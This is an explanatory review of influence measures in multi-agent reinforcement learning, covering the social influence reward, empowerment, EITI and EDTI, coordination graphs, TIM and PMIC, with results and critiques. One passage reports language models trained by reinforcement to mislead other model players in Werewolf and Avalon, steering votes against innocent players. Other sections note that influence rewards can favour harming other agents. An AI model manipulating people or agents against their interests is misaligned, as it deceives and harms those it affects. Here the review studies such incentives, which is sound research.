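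In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. An agent cannot pick apples while cleaning, so the others can eat the apples its work produces. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. Agents that pick a patch bare get more apples at first, but then the patch stops producing.

The agents learned with A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, from images of the nearby part of the grid. Without an influence reward, each was a naive learner. The table compares the final collective rewards with those of inequity aversion, an earlier method by Edward Hughes and others that penalises agents for earning more or less than the rest of the group. Inequity-averse agents need to see each other's rewards, whereas influence agents see only each other's actions.

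| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat plain A3C in both games, but none of them beats inequity aversion in both. The version with a learned model does better than inequity aversion in Cleanup and worse in Harvest, and the other two do the reverse.

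### Three versions of the influence reward

In the basic version, the training program reads the other agents' policy networks directly, so it can compute exactly how they would respond to a counterfactual action. Only some agents are influencers, and they act first, which prevents two agents from influencing each other. Jaques and colleagues compared these agents with plain A3C and with agents that could see everyone's actions but had no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped, and adding the reward eventually helped significantly more.

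The best Cleanup setting had only one influencer. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples, but the influencer moved only to go for an apple, so an agent that could not see the apples could infer from the influencer's movements whether any had grown. At one moment of high influence, the influencer set off towards an apple outside another agent's view, and that agent's action probabilities changed. At another, the influencer turned away from the apple patch, so an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet.

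The second version has an explicit communication channel. At each step every agent sends one symbol, which all the others receive on the next step. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and earlier studies had found that self-interested agents don't learn to use such a channel effectively. Here the agents' movements are trained only on reward from the environment, while their choice of symbols is also trained on influence. A message's influence is the KL divergence between the listener's next action probabilities given that message and the average of those probabilities over all the messages the speaker might have sent. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the choice of symbols on influence alone ($\alpha = 0$).

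Influence-trained speakers matched their symbols to their own actions more consistently than other speakers did. But an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, and Jaques and colleagues found strong coordination between symbols and listeners' actions only in those steps. This result is partly built into the comparison, because they measured coordination as the mutual information between a symbol and the listener's next action, which is nearly the same quantity as influence.

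Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more by messages tended to earn more reward themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages carrying useful information, but it could also arise if some runs trained better than others and produced both more influence and more reward.

In the third version, each agent has a second network that models the other agents, so it does not need access to their networks. This model learns from the actions the agent observes and predicts the others' next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view. To calculate its influence, the agent feeds its possible actions into the model and compares the predictions. Every agent can now influence every other, because the measure is the effect on the other's action one step later.

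The model of other agents is an ordinary opponent model that is also used to compute the influence reward. To separate the effects of these two uses, Jaques and colleagues trained agents that had the model but received no reward for influence. These agents did better than plain A3C, so learning to predict the others was useful in itself. Agents that also received the influence reward did consistently better still.

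Errors in the model become errors in the reward. To limit them, the agent earns influence reward only for influencing agents it can currently see, which may also encourage agents to stay close together. Rare actions also cause errors because the agent sees few responses to them. If $k$ plays R in 1% of 1,000 steps, it sees only about ten responses to R. Suppose that $j$ ignores $k$ and goes left with probability 0.9 at every step. There is about a 7% chance that $j$ goes left seven times or fewer in those ten steps. If it goes left exactly seven times, a model based on simple counts would give R a score of about 0.22 bits, though the true influence is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so these errors do not cancel out.

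### How strong the evidence is

The main results are for each method's best hyperparameter setting, over five random seeds. Choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate every method's results, and it may inflate those of the influence reward most because that method has additional settings to tune. Jaques and colleagues searched the shared settings as thoroughly for the baselines as for the influence agents. They also compared the five best settings of each method, and the influence agents still performed better.

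The Harvest averages include only runs in which all five agents learned to collect apples. Runs in which one agent never learned to do so can score very highly, because fewer agents deplete the supply. Excluding them is therefore reasonable, and earlier work did the same.

Collective reward can also be high when the outcome is unequal. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents directly on the whole group's reward, the collective score rose in both games, but in every Cleanup solution that scored above 20, at least one agent ended with a return of zero or less. So they also multiplied the collective reward by a measure of equality, and the influence agents did best on that score too.

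The comparison with inequity aversion is less clear. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) compared published learning curves for the original five-agent Cleanup map. Inequity aversion reached about 250 after 160 million steps, while social influence reached 200 after 300 million. The social influence result is for the basic influence reward, not the learned-model version that later reached 392.

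These results have little independent support. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020), a master's thesis, tested several kinds of agent in both games, with and without intrinsic rewards. It found no conclusive evidence that such rewards changed the results with PPO, another standard learning algorithm, and PPO could not succeed in Harvest at all. Heemskerk did not tune the hyperparameters, so the thesis does not refute results obtained with a different algorithm and careful tuning, but it suggests that the influence reward cannot simply be added to any learner. timf34's copy of the open-source code for the games, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, does not settle the question either, because it has learning curves only for untuned PPO and its notes describe A3C as untested.

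Agents can also avoid sharing rewards without using an influence reward. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happen to the others. An agent that gets 1 for an apple assumes that another agent also gets 1 for an apple, so it can be averse to inequality without access to the other's reward. In Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a third game, the best agents of this kind earned more collective reward than plain PPO.

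### Empowerment

The influence reward is a social relative of empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information that an agent could achieve between its actions and the future state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s' \mid s)$$

The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, so it does not depend on how the agent actually chooses them. For $k$'s effect on $j$, the maximum is 0.531 bits whether $k$ plays L half the time or 99% of the time.

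*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) uses the term instrumental empowerment for the most influence one agent could have on another's future action. Its method analyses agents after they have been trained. It goes through a game one agent's action at a time and measures how much each action changes how certain the other agents are about what to do.

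The change in certainty differs from the influence reward when an action changes which option another agent favours. If $j$'s probabilities of left and right go from 50–50 to 90–10, its certainty rises by 0.53 bits. If they go from 90–10 to 10–90, the KL divergence is 2.54 bits but the change in certainty is zero, because $j$ is as sure of going right as it was of going left. Selmonaj and colleagues add measures based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence to detect such changes.

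When one agent makes another more certain about what to do, it may be helping. In a foraging game where the agents had to surround an apple together, one agent moved below the apple, which made it clearer where its teammates should go. Their expected returns rose along with their certainty. In a game of tag, though, the prey also became more certain as the predators approached, probably because it was fleeing. Interpreting the measure therefore requires some knowledge of the game.

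*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) models agents that each seek control over their own future. Each agent treats the others' actions as interference that makes this harder. It gains nothing directly from influencing them, yet agents may still end up controlling each other. In one simulation, an elastic tendon connected the tips of two pendulums, and each agent could turn only its own pendulum. A much stronger agent swung its pendulum upright and held the other down, but agents of similar strength could both reach the upright position.

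Under ordinary flocking rules, 125 simulated agents lined up in one direction, and each then had little control over its own heading. When the agents instead maximised their own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

Shah and colleagues also tried an altruistic version, in which one pendulum agent maximised the other's empowerment. Its partner could then reach the upright position in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone. The altruistic agent increased its partner's control over the partner's own future, whereas an agent with the social influence reward might gain by reducing that control.

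### Influence that does not help the other agent

The influence reward does not depend on whether the change is good for the other agent. In the earlier doorway example, robot B goes with probability 0.8 if A stops and 0.3 if A edges forward. If A does each half the time, A receives 0.20 bits for stopping, which usually lets B through, and 0.18 bits for edging forward, which usually makes B wait. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others non-cooperatively, and say that the outcome may depend on the environment and on the balance between influence and ordinary reward.

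In a small test designed for the study, rewarding influence led one agent to help another. One agent was shut in a box, and the other could either open the box or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. After ordinary training, the free agent opened the box in 0% of episodes. With the influence reward, it opened the box in 88%, usually within the first few steps, and its influence score jumped when it did. But opening the box was the only special action available. Shutting a free agent in would also change what that agent does next, so an influence reward could encourage that too.

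Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids the problem. A listener can ignore a message, whereas a robot cannot ignore another robot blocking the door. The listener's movements are also trained only on its own reward from the environment, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it. They add that because their agents met repeatedly, a speaker that sent unreliable messages would lose influence over time. There may be no such penalty in one-off meetings. The argument also depends on the listener continuing to learn, and quickly enough to stop trusting an unreliable speaker.

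Language models can be trained to influence listeners against the listeners' interests. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to play games with hidden roles against other language models. In One Night Werewolf, the trained model played the Minion, who knows which player is the Werewolf and wins if the Werewolf's team wins. It earned reward when the other players voted for an innocent player of its choosing. Over training, the share of votes for that player rose by 2.1% to 28.7%, depending on the model. The Werewolf team's win rate also rose for all five models, by 4.1% to 48.0%. The other players were pretrained models that did not learn alongside the Minion, so they had no chance to learn to ignore it.

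Zhang and colleagues measured influence with a direct counterfactual in a second game, Avalon. The other players voted on a proposed team once without the trained model's message and once after reading it. The model's reward depended on the final result and on how far the votes moved towards a chosen target. The social influence reward, by contrast, can be as high for a vote that moves the wrong way as for one that moves the right way. All five models got the intended vote more often over training, with improvements of 10.6% to 21.3%.

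An agent can also harm its own side by influencing others without understanding them. In Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues gave untrained models on the good side two kinds of instruction. The first was to keep track of who was probably a werewolf, which is a form of opponent modelling. The second was to plan the effect they wanted to have on the other players. The table shows the good side's win rate.

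| Model | Neither | Opponent modelling | Influence planning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Every model did best with both instructions, though some of the differences are small. For Qwen3-4B, planning influence cut the win rate from 21% to 12% when used alone, but raised it from 30% to 34% when added to opponent modelling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasion helps only when the agent aims it at the right player, and that it otherwise spreads mistaken suspicions.

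Some later methods filter out harmful influence, and others give more reward for influence when the affected agent does well. PIMAEX, short for Peer-Incentivized Multi-Agent Exploration, takes the second approach. It is the work of Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, who combined influence with rewards for curiosity to make agents explore more. An agent sends messages to its peers and earns an extra reward with three terms:

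$$r_k^{\mathrm{infl}} = \sum_{j \neq k} \big( w_1\, c_{kj} + w_2\, c_{kj}\, r_j + w_3\, v_{kj} \big)$$

Here $c_{kj}$ is the influence of $k$'s message on $j$'s policy, measured much as in the social influence reward; $r_j$ is $j$'s reward; and $v_{kj}$ is the message's effect on $j$'s estimate of its future return. Kölle and colleagues draw the counterfactual messages uniformly instead of from the sender's policy. In the earlier example, L and R would then both score 0.531 bits however often $k$ played them, so $k$ would no longer earn more for an action just because it was rare.

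The terms were tested in a game where four agents had to balance consuming against exploring. Agents with only the first term explored the most, but agents with only the second earned the highest returns. This would be expected if rewarding influence alone increases activity of every kind and factoring in the peer's reward favours the useful kinds, though each method had only three training runs. The second term can also reward harmful messages. If $j$ would have earned 10 anyway and $k$'s message lowers this to 9, $k$ still gets a large reward, because $j$ is doing well for other reasons. Only the third term measures how the message changes what $j$ can expect to earn.

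## Influence on another agent's situation and returns

The social influence reward is zero whenever the other agent would act the same way whatever the first agent did. But an agent can affect another's situation or returns without changing the other's actions. It can open a door the other is already walking towards, block a corridor the other needs, or pick the last apples in a patch before the other gets there. Researchers measure state influence or return influence to capture these effects.

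### Changing where the other agent ends up

In 2020, Tonghan Wang and three co-authors proposed two training rewards of this kind to help cooperating agents explore. In many joint tasks, no agent receives a reward until several agents have done the right things in the right order, so agents that explore separately may never find the reward. Wang's team reasoned that agents should spend more time at interaction points, the configurations in which one agent's behaviour changes what happens to another.

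The first reward is called exploration via information-theoretic influence, or EITI. Agent $i$ receives

$$r + u_i + \beta \log \frac{p(s_j' \mid s_i, s_j, a_i, a_j)}{p(s_j' \mid s_j, a_j)}$$

where $r$ is the reward from the environment, $u_i$ is a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and $\beta$ is a weight. Both probabilities are for agent $j$'s next state, $s_j'$. The one on top takes into account what both agents are doing and where they are. The one below uses only $j$'s own state and action, and averages over whatever $i$ usually does under its current policy.

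Suppose robot B keeps walking toward a door that opens only while robot A stands on a switch. A's current policy puts it on the switch 10% of the time. When B gets through, the probability of that outcome is 1 given A's position and 0.1 if A's position is unknown, so the log ratio is $\ln(1/0.1)$, about 2.30. When A is elsewhere and B stays put, the log ratio is $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11. The expected log ratio is 0.33 nats, which is the mutual information between A's behaviour and B's next state, given B's own state and action. The social influence reward would be zero here, because B takes the same action whether or not A is on the switch.

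The two rewards can also disagree the other way round. If A flashes a light and B turns left on seeing it, A has influenced B's action. But once we know B's position and that it turned left, knowing about the light doesn't help us predict where B will be next. The log ratio is zero, so EITI gives A no reward for the signal.

### Weighting the change by its value

EITI gives A the same 2.30 whether the door leads to treasure or to an empty cupboard. Wang's team addressed this with a second reward, exploration via decision-theoretic influence, or EDTI. It uses a measure they call the Value of Interaction, which weights each effect by what it is worth to the other agent. Agent $i$ receives

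$$r + u_i + \beta \Big( u_j + \gamma \Big(1 - \frac{p(s_j' \mid s_j, a_j)}{p(s_j' \mid s_i, s_j, a_i, a_j)}\Big) V_j(s') \Big)$$

The term $u_j$ covers the other agent's immediate reward. The last part, the transition term, is the discounted value of $j$'s next state multiplied by a factor that depends on the same two probabilities as EITI. In the door example, the factor is $1 - 0.1/1 = 0.9$ when B gets through. A therefore receives 0.9 times the discounted value of being behind the door, which is zero if that state has no value.

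The factor never exceeds EITI's log ratio, because $\log x \ge 1 - 1/x$ for any positive $x$. It also never exceeds 1, whereas the log ratio grows without limit as an event becomes rarer. If A used the switch only 0.1% of the time, the log ratio would be 6.9 and the factor 0.999. With more than two agents, Wang's team add up the effects on each of the others.

Both terms depend on A's habits, as the social influence reward does. Suppose B's discounted value is 10 behind the door and 5 in front of it. The table compares two habits, and its last column shows how far A's choice moves B's expected return from its average under each habit.

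| A's habit | A's choice now | EITI term | EDTI transition term | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open 10% of the time | Open | 2.30 | 9.0 | +4.5 |
| Door open 10% of the time | Shut | 0.11 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Door open 90% of the time | Open | 0.11 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Door open 90% of the time | Shut | 2.30 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

When the door is usually shut, both terms favour opening it, which is what B needs. When it is usually open, both favour shutting it, even though this reduces B's return by 4.5. EITI favours shutting it because it contains no information about value. EDTI does so because it scores only the outcome that occurred. When A shuts the door, A gets credit for the value of the room B stays in, with no deduction for the better room B would probably have reached.

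This probably did little harm in the tasks Wang's team studied, because the agents shared the environment's reward and A would lose too if B never got through. Waiting in front of the door is also worth little before anyone has found a reward. But if the agents had separate interests, a high score on either measure would not show that A was helping.

Another way to make A hold doors open is to reward it for giving B more options. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach within a few steps. In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. The leader already had its own policy, and the helper was not told the leader's goal. Shutting the door, however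 unusual an action, would reduce the leader's options and therefore the helper's reward.

Counting reachable states is impractical in large environments, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also used the entropy of the leader's future state, a measure of how varied that state is likely to be. They had to condition the entropy on the helper's actions because the helper's position is part of the state, and the helper could otherwise have raised its score by moving at random. The method resembles the altruistic form of empowerment described earlier, but it needs only observations of the environment, not a simulator. Across three environments, the helpers did about as well as agents trained directly to cooperate, and sometimes better. In some cases, however, more options for the leader did not mean more reward.

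### Doors, boxes and a beast

Wang's team tested EITI and EDTI in grid games with very sparse rewards. They trained all the agents with PPO and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

In Pass, two agents start in the same room of a 30-by-30 maze and earn a reward only when both are in the other room. The door between the rooms opens while an agent stands on a switch, and each room has one switch. One agent therefore has to stand on the first switch while the other goes through, and the other must then find the second switch and stand on it so that the first can follow. Secret-Room is similar, but the first room has doors to three small rooms, and only one of these leads to a reward. In Push-Box, two agents have to push a box to the wall, and it moves only if both push in the same direction at the same time.

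The Island task gives two agents a tempting alternative to cooperation, which is to collect nine treasures worth 10 each. They do this fastest by spreading out. They can also earn 300 by working together to kill a beast that would defeat either of them alone. A larger version has four agents and a stronger beast.

The baselines included plain PPO, PPO with several kinds of curiosity, and a centralised controller that chose both agents' actions. Wang's team also tested the social influence reward with curiosity added, and versions of EDTI with parts removed. One of these versions, "plus V", gave each agent the other's curiosity bonus and value without working out how much of either the agent had caused.

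In Pass, EITI and EDTI learned the solution much more efficiently than any other method. The centralised controller and two other baselines also learned it, but agents trained with the social influence reward did not. This fits the door example above, where that reward is zero. Plus V did badly because the other agent's value rises and falls for many reasons, including that agent's own exploration.

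Maps of where agents earned influence rewards help explain the difference between EITI and EDTI. In Pass, EITI identified the switches and the door within 100 training updates. EDTI took up to 2,100 because it first needed a reasonable estimate of the other agent's value. In Secret-Room, only two of the six pairings of a switch with a door it controls help the agents reach the reward. After 7,400 updates, EITI still gave equal influence rewards at all three doors, while EDTI gave more at the door that helps the agents reach the reward. Agents trained with EDTI also earned more reward.

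In Push-Box, an agent that pushes alone does not move, but it moves one cell if its partner pushes too, so each agent's push changes the other's next state. The baselines earned little if any reward there, while EITI and EDTI did much better. EITI and EDTI also learned to catch the beast quickly in Island. Wang's team concluded that EITI does better when every interaction leads towards a reward, and that EDTI does better otherwise because it can ignore the interactions that don't.

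### A later comparison

Wang's team plotted reward against the number of training updates, which does not show how much experience each update uses. In *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021) reran the published code for EITI and EDTI and counted environment steps instead. They compared both methods with their own, CMAE, which does not measure influence. CMAE chooses a rarely visited configuration as a shared goal and trains all the agents to reach it. The table shows how many million steps each method needed to reach a given success rate.

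| Task | Success rate | EITI | EDTI | CMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80% | 384 | 381 | 2.4 |
| Secret-Room | 80% | 448 | 382 | 2.4 |
| Push-Box | 80% | 307 | 160 | 2.3 |
| Island | 20% | 480 | 322 | 7.5 |
| Island | 50% | over 500 | over 500 | 13.9 |

CMAE starts by exploring only a few variables at a time, which suits these tasks. In Push-Box, which uses a 15-by-15 grid, two agents and a box have about 11.4 million possible arrangements, but the reward depends only on which of the 225 cells the box is in.

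Differences in training also contribute to the gap. By default, the EITI and EDTI code collects 512 steps from each of 32 parallel copies of the game before every update, or 16,384 steps in all, so 3 million steps allow only about 183 updates. Liu and colleagues tried collecting fewer steps per update, but this made both methods worse in Secret-Room. CMAE also used Q-learning, with a table of values in most of these tasks, while EITI and EDTI used PPO. A fairer test of influence as a guide to exploration would combine each kind of bonus with the same learning algorithm.

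The later runs only partly support the rule about when to use which method. EDTI was again faster in Secret-Room. But in Pass, where every interaction helps, the two methods were about equally fast, and in Push-Box EDTI needed about half as many steps. If the later runs used the default settings, reaching 80% success in Pass took about 23,000 updates, while in the original experiment the agents learned the solution within 9,000. The two experiments may have used different settings or success thresholds, so this is not clearly a failed replication, but it does make the original learning speeds hard to rely on.

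### Recording which agents matter to each other

In many systems, an agent needs only to know which others it should coordinate with. A coordination graph records this with a node for each agent and an edge between agents whose actions matter jointly. Carlos Guestrin and others introduced these graphs in 2002. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define them through the reward. A region $C$ is a group of agents whose joint state and action affect one component of the reward, and the total reward is the sum over regions:

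$$R(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{C} R_C(s_C, \mathbf{a}_C)$$

The main benefit is a smaller decision problem. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. If the agents interact only in pairs, the values of all these joint actions in a given state can be computed from 1,125 numbers, 25 for each of the 45 pairs. The agents can then agree on a joint action by passing messages along the edges.

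Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assume that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, which they describe as the usual design in multi-agent test environments. Agents then affect each other only through the reward, for example when two agents are penalised for colliding but neither blocks the other's way. One agent could therefore greatly reduce another's return without influencing its state, and the EITI term would always be zero.

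If agents do affect each other's states, a graph can also show how far an effect might travel. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that influence spreads by at most one edge per time step when each agent directly affects only its neighbours. An action therefore cannot affect the reward of an agent three edges away before the third step. An agent that learns from the group's total reward can ignore the rewards its actions have not had time to affect, without changing the direction in which it should update its policy.

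An edge is either present or absent, which is crude because most agents in a shared space affect each other a little. Some methods calculate a graded measure first and then apply a cut-off. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, measure how much the estimated payoff for a pair of agents varies with their actions. They prove that the smaller the variance, the less likely removing the edge is to change which actions the agents choose. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) calculates the mutual information between an agent's action and the change in each state variable, given the other agents' actions. Variables that score above a threshold are within that action's influence scope. A robot's walking action would have its own position in scope, but usually not the positions of other robots. The method then uses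 these scopes to determine which agents get credit for a result.

### Measuring influence on expected return

Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out what any graded measure of this kind should have in common. They call it an influence measurement function. It gives every ordered pair of agents a number $\Psi_{ij}$ that is zero or more, and the number is positive exactly when agent $i$ can change agent $j$'s expected return by changing its own action:

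$$\Psi_{ij} > 0 \iff Q_j^{\pi}(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \neq Q_j^{\pi}(s, \hat{a}_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \ \text{ for some } s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i, \hat{a}_i$$

A total influence measurement function indicates whether one agent influences another in any state, and a state influence measurement function indicates whether it does so in a particular state. A coordination graph gives the simplest version, with 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge. The definition specifies only when the value must be zero, so researchers can choose a scale to suit their purpose.

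The condition still excludes the earlier measures. The social influence reward is positive when A changes B's action in a way that makes no difference to B's return, and zero when A opens a door B was going to try anyway. EITI and EDTI's transition term are both positive even when the rooms on both sides of the door are equally good. If both rooms were worth 5 to B, and the door was open 10% of the time, EDTI's term would average 0.9 even though A could not affect B's return.

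The measure that Pieroth and colleagues propose starts from the impact sample. This is the gap between the best and the worst that agent $i$ could do for agent $j$, while everyone else's current action stays the same:

$$U_{i \to j}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \max_{a_i'} Q_j^{\pi}(s, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - \min_{a_i'} Q_j^{\pi}(s, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

The total impact measurement, or TIM, is the average impact sample over the states and joint actions that occur under the agents' policies:

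$$\mathrm{TIM}_{i \to j}(\pi) = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, U_{i \to j}(s, \mathbf{a})$$

where $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the long-run share of time spent in state $s$. The state impact measurement, or SIM, averages only over the actions in one state. Pieroth and colleagues developed both for systems that run indefinitely, such as energy networks. There $Q_j^{\pi}$ counts how far $j$'s future rewards exceed its long-run average, instead of discounting them. The impact sample can use discounted values in the same way, which makes the door example easier to follow.

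When B is at the door, its value is 10 if A holds the switch down and 5 if A does not, so the impact sample is 5. The sample stays at 5 whether A uses the switch 10% or 90% of the time, provided that B's two values do not change. It would be zero if both rooms were equally good. If B is at the door in only 2% of time steps and A can't affect it at any other time, SIM is 5 at the door but TIM is only 0.1. TIM can therefore be low even when one agent strongly affects the other at rare moments.

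The impact sample has no sign, so it does not show whether A usually helps B or harms it. It also includes actions that A almost never takes. If A could push B down a flight of stairs, A's measured impact near the stairs would be large even if A had never done so. Empowerment also describes what an agent could do, whereas EITI and EDTI measure the effect of what A did.

### Errors, convergence and tests

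In practice, nobody knows the true action values, so agents have to estimate them. Pieroth and colleagues prove that the error in TIM is at most twice the largest error in the estimated values $\hat{Q}_j$:

$$\big| \mathrm{TIM}_{i \to j} - \widehat{\mathrm{TIM}}_{i \to j} \big| \le 2 \max_{s, \mathbf{a}} \big| Q_j^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{a}) - \hat{Q}_j(s, \mathbf{a}) \big|$$

The factor of two arises because the maximum and the minimum can each be wrong by as much as the value estimates are. If every value estimate is within 0.5 of the truth, the estimate of a true impact of 5 will be between 4 and 6. The same bound holds for SIM in a single state.

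When the true impact is zero, errors can only raise the estimate, because the gap between a maximum and a minimum cannot be negative. Any noise then makes independent agents look connected. If the estimates for different actions had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average false impact would be about 0.56 with two actions and 1.16 with five. Using TIM to decide which agents are independent therefore requires a threshold above zero, and a higher one for agents with more actions.

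Agents can estimate TIM while they are still learning the action values. At each step they calculate an impact sample from the current estimates and move their running average $\nu$ a little towards it:

$$\nu_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha_t)\, \nu_t + \alpha_t\, \hat{U}_{i \to j}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

With suitable step sizes $\alpha_t$, the running average converges with probability 1. The proof requires fixed policies that give every action a nonzero probability, a system that keeps returning to all its states, and value estimates that converge. The limit is the TIM implied by the values those estimates converge to, so if these values are wrong, the error bound still applies. Pieroth and colleagues also prove that TIM and SIM change continuously with the agents' policies, so a small policy update does not suddenly make an estimate useless. This is weaker than a proof of convergence while the agents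 learn.

Pieroth and colleagues first tested the method in small random environments with five agents, five states and two actions per agent, where they could calculate the correct answers. Over 50 random seeds, the errors fell steadily for fixed policies and more slowly when the agents were learning. The final errors were larger when fewer agents depended on each other, which they attribute to the false impacts between independent agents.

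The second test was a coin game for three agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent had its own type of coin but earned 1 for picking up any coin. Agent 2 lost 2 whenever agent 1 took one of its coins, and agent 3 lost 2 whenever either of the others took one of its coins. Agent 1 had no such penalty. The agents learned with PPO and collected coins greedily, regardless of type.

The TIM estimates followed the penalties. Agent 1 had a high impact on all three agents, agent 2 on itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly on itself. The method used only the observed states, actions and rewards, with no other information about the rules. SIM also detected differences between positions. Agent 1's impact on agent 2 was high when agent 1 stood next to one of agent 2's coins, and much lower when it stood next to one of its own. These SIM estimates varied so much between runs that Pieroth and colleagues compared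 only the two positions and did not interpret the values themselves. They also had no correct values to check the coin game estimates against, and the neural networks they used may not satisfy the conditions of the convergence proof. The results show that the method ranks influence sensibly in a game whose structure is already known.

### Counterfactual actions and rewards

Pieroth and colleagues say that, unlike earlier measures, their method needs neither estimates of the environment's transition probabilities nor data on counterfactual actions. The first claim is straightforward, because the agents learn action values directly from experience. The second needs some qualification, because the method has to evaluate actions that agent $i$ did not take in order to find the maximum and minimum. It does this with a learned value function, so it doesn't need a simulator to replay the same moment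 with a different action, or access to another agent's policy network. But the value function must be trained on data in which agent $i$ takes those actions at other times, which is why the theory requires every action to have some chance of occurring. If A has almost never left the switch, the estimate of how leaving would affect B will be poor.

The method also makes it easier for an agent to measure how much others influence it than how much it influences them. Each agent can learn its own action values from its own rewards and everyone's actions, so B can calculate A's influence on it. A cannot calculate that influence unless it knows B's rewards or B shares its value estimates.

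TIM and SIM describe a system with given policies, and Pieroth and colleagues leave using these measures in training to future work. A user could rank agents by how much they affect B, for example to decide which ones belong in B's coordination group. If the impact sample were used as a training reward, it would be the same whichever action A chose, because it covers all the actions A could take. At the switch, A would receive 5 whether it opened the door or left it shut. The reward would draw A towards places where its choices matter to B, but would give it no reason to choose well there.

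## Rewarding only delayed or useful influence

The social influence reward and EITI measure an agent's effect on another agent's next action or next state. In a team with a shared reward, this means an agent gets no influence reward for an action that helps a teammate only several steps later. It can also get influence reward for an effect that hurts the team.

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with predators that hunt a prey together. In the first picture, predator a gives way to predator b. This brings a no closer to the prey, but a few steps later b reaches a better position for the capture. In the second picture, a cuts across b's route, which changes b's path a great deal but leaves the team worse placed. A one-step influence reward would favour the second move. EDTI made an early attempt to filter out useless influence by weighting influence by value,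 and several later methods have tried other filters.

### Separating good coordination from bad

*PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) showed that rewarding mutual information can keep a team from improving. In the paper's game Wildlife Rescue, two agents each go to one of three animals, and the team's reward depends on both choices.

| | Second goes to A | Second goes to B | Second goes to C |
|---|---|---|---|
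| First goes to A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First goes to B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First goes to C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents do best if they go to A together. But an agent whose partner chooses at random earns an average of −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 3.7 from C, so inexperienced agents tend to settle on C. A reward for mutual information may not help them switch to A. If the agents use a shared cue to go to B together half the time and to C together half the time, their choices have one bit of mutual information and they earn 6 on average. A pair that always goes to A earns 11, but its mutual information is zero because neither choice ever varies. In Li and colleagues' tests, two methods that maximise mutual information settled on an inferior rescue more often than their own method did.

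That method, Progressive Mutual Information Collaboration or PMIC, uses the mutual information between the state of the whole game and the joint action:

$$I(s; \mathbf{a}) = H(\mathbf{a}) - H(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$$

where $H$ is entropy. It is high when the team does many different things overall but acts predictably in each state. It does not measure one agent's influence on another, so nobody has to compute it separately for every pair.

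PMIC keeps two stores of past episodes. An episode enters the positive store if its return beats both the recent average and the worst episode already there. All other episodes enter the negative store. One neural network estimates the mutual information from the positive store and another from the negative store, and the team's reward at each step becomes

$$r_t + \alpha\, \hat{I}^{+}(s_t; \mathbf{a}_t) - \beta\, \hat{I}^{-}(s_t; \mathbf{a}_t)$$

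The agents therefore earn more for acting as they did in their best episodes and less for acting as they did in the others. The standard for a best episode rises as better episodes replace worse ones in the positive store.

Li and colleagues checked that the choice of episodes matters. Training the positive estimator only on episodes in which both agents went to C led new agents to settle on an inferior rescue. Training it on episodes in which both went to A led them to A quickly. In another test, they switched on the negative term for a team that had been stuck for 2 million steps, and the team's reward gradually rose. Both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, need tuning for each environment.

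PMIC rates whole episodes, which is crude. If agent a cuts across agent b's route but the team still catches the prey, that move enters the positive store along with the useful ones.

### Seeking situations where influence is possible

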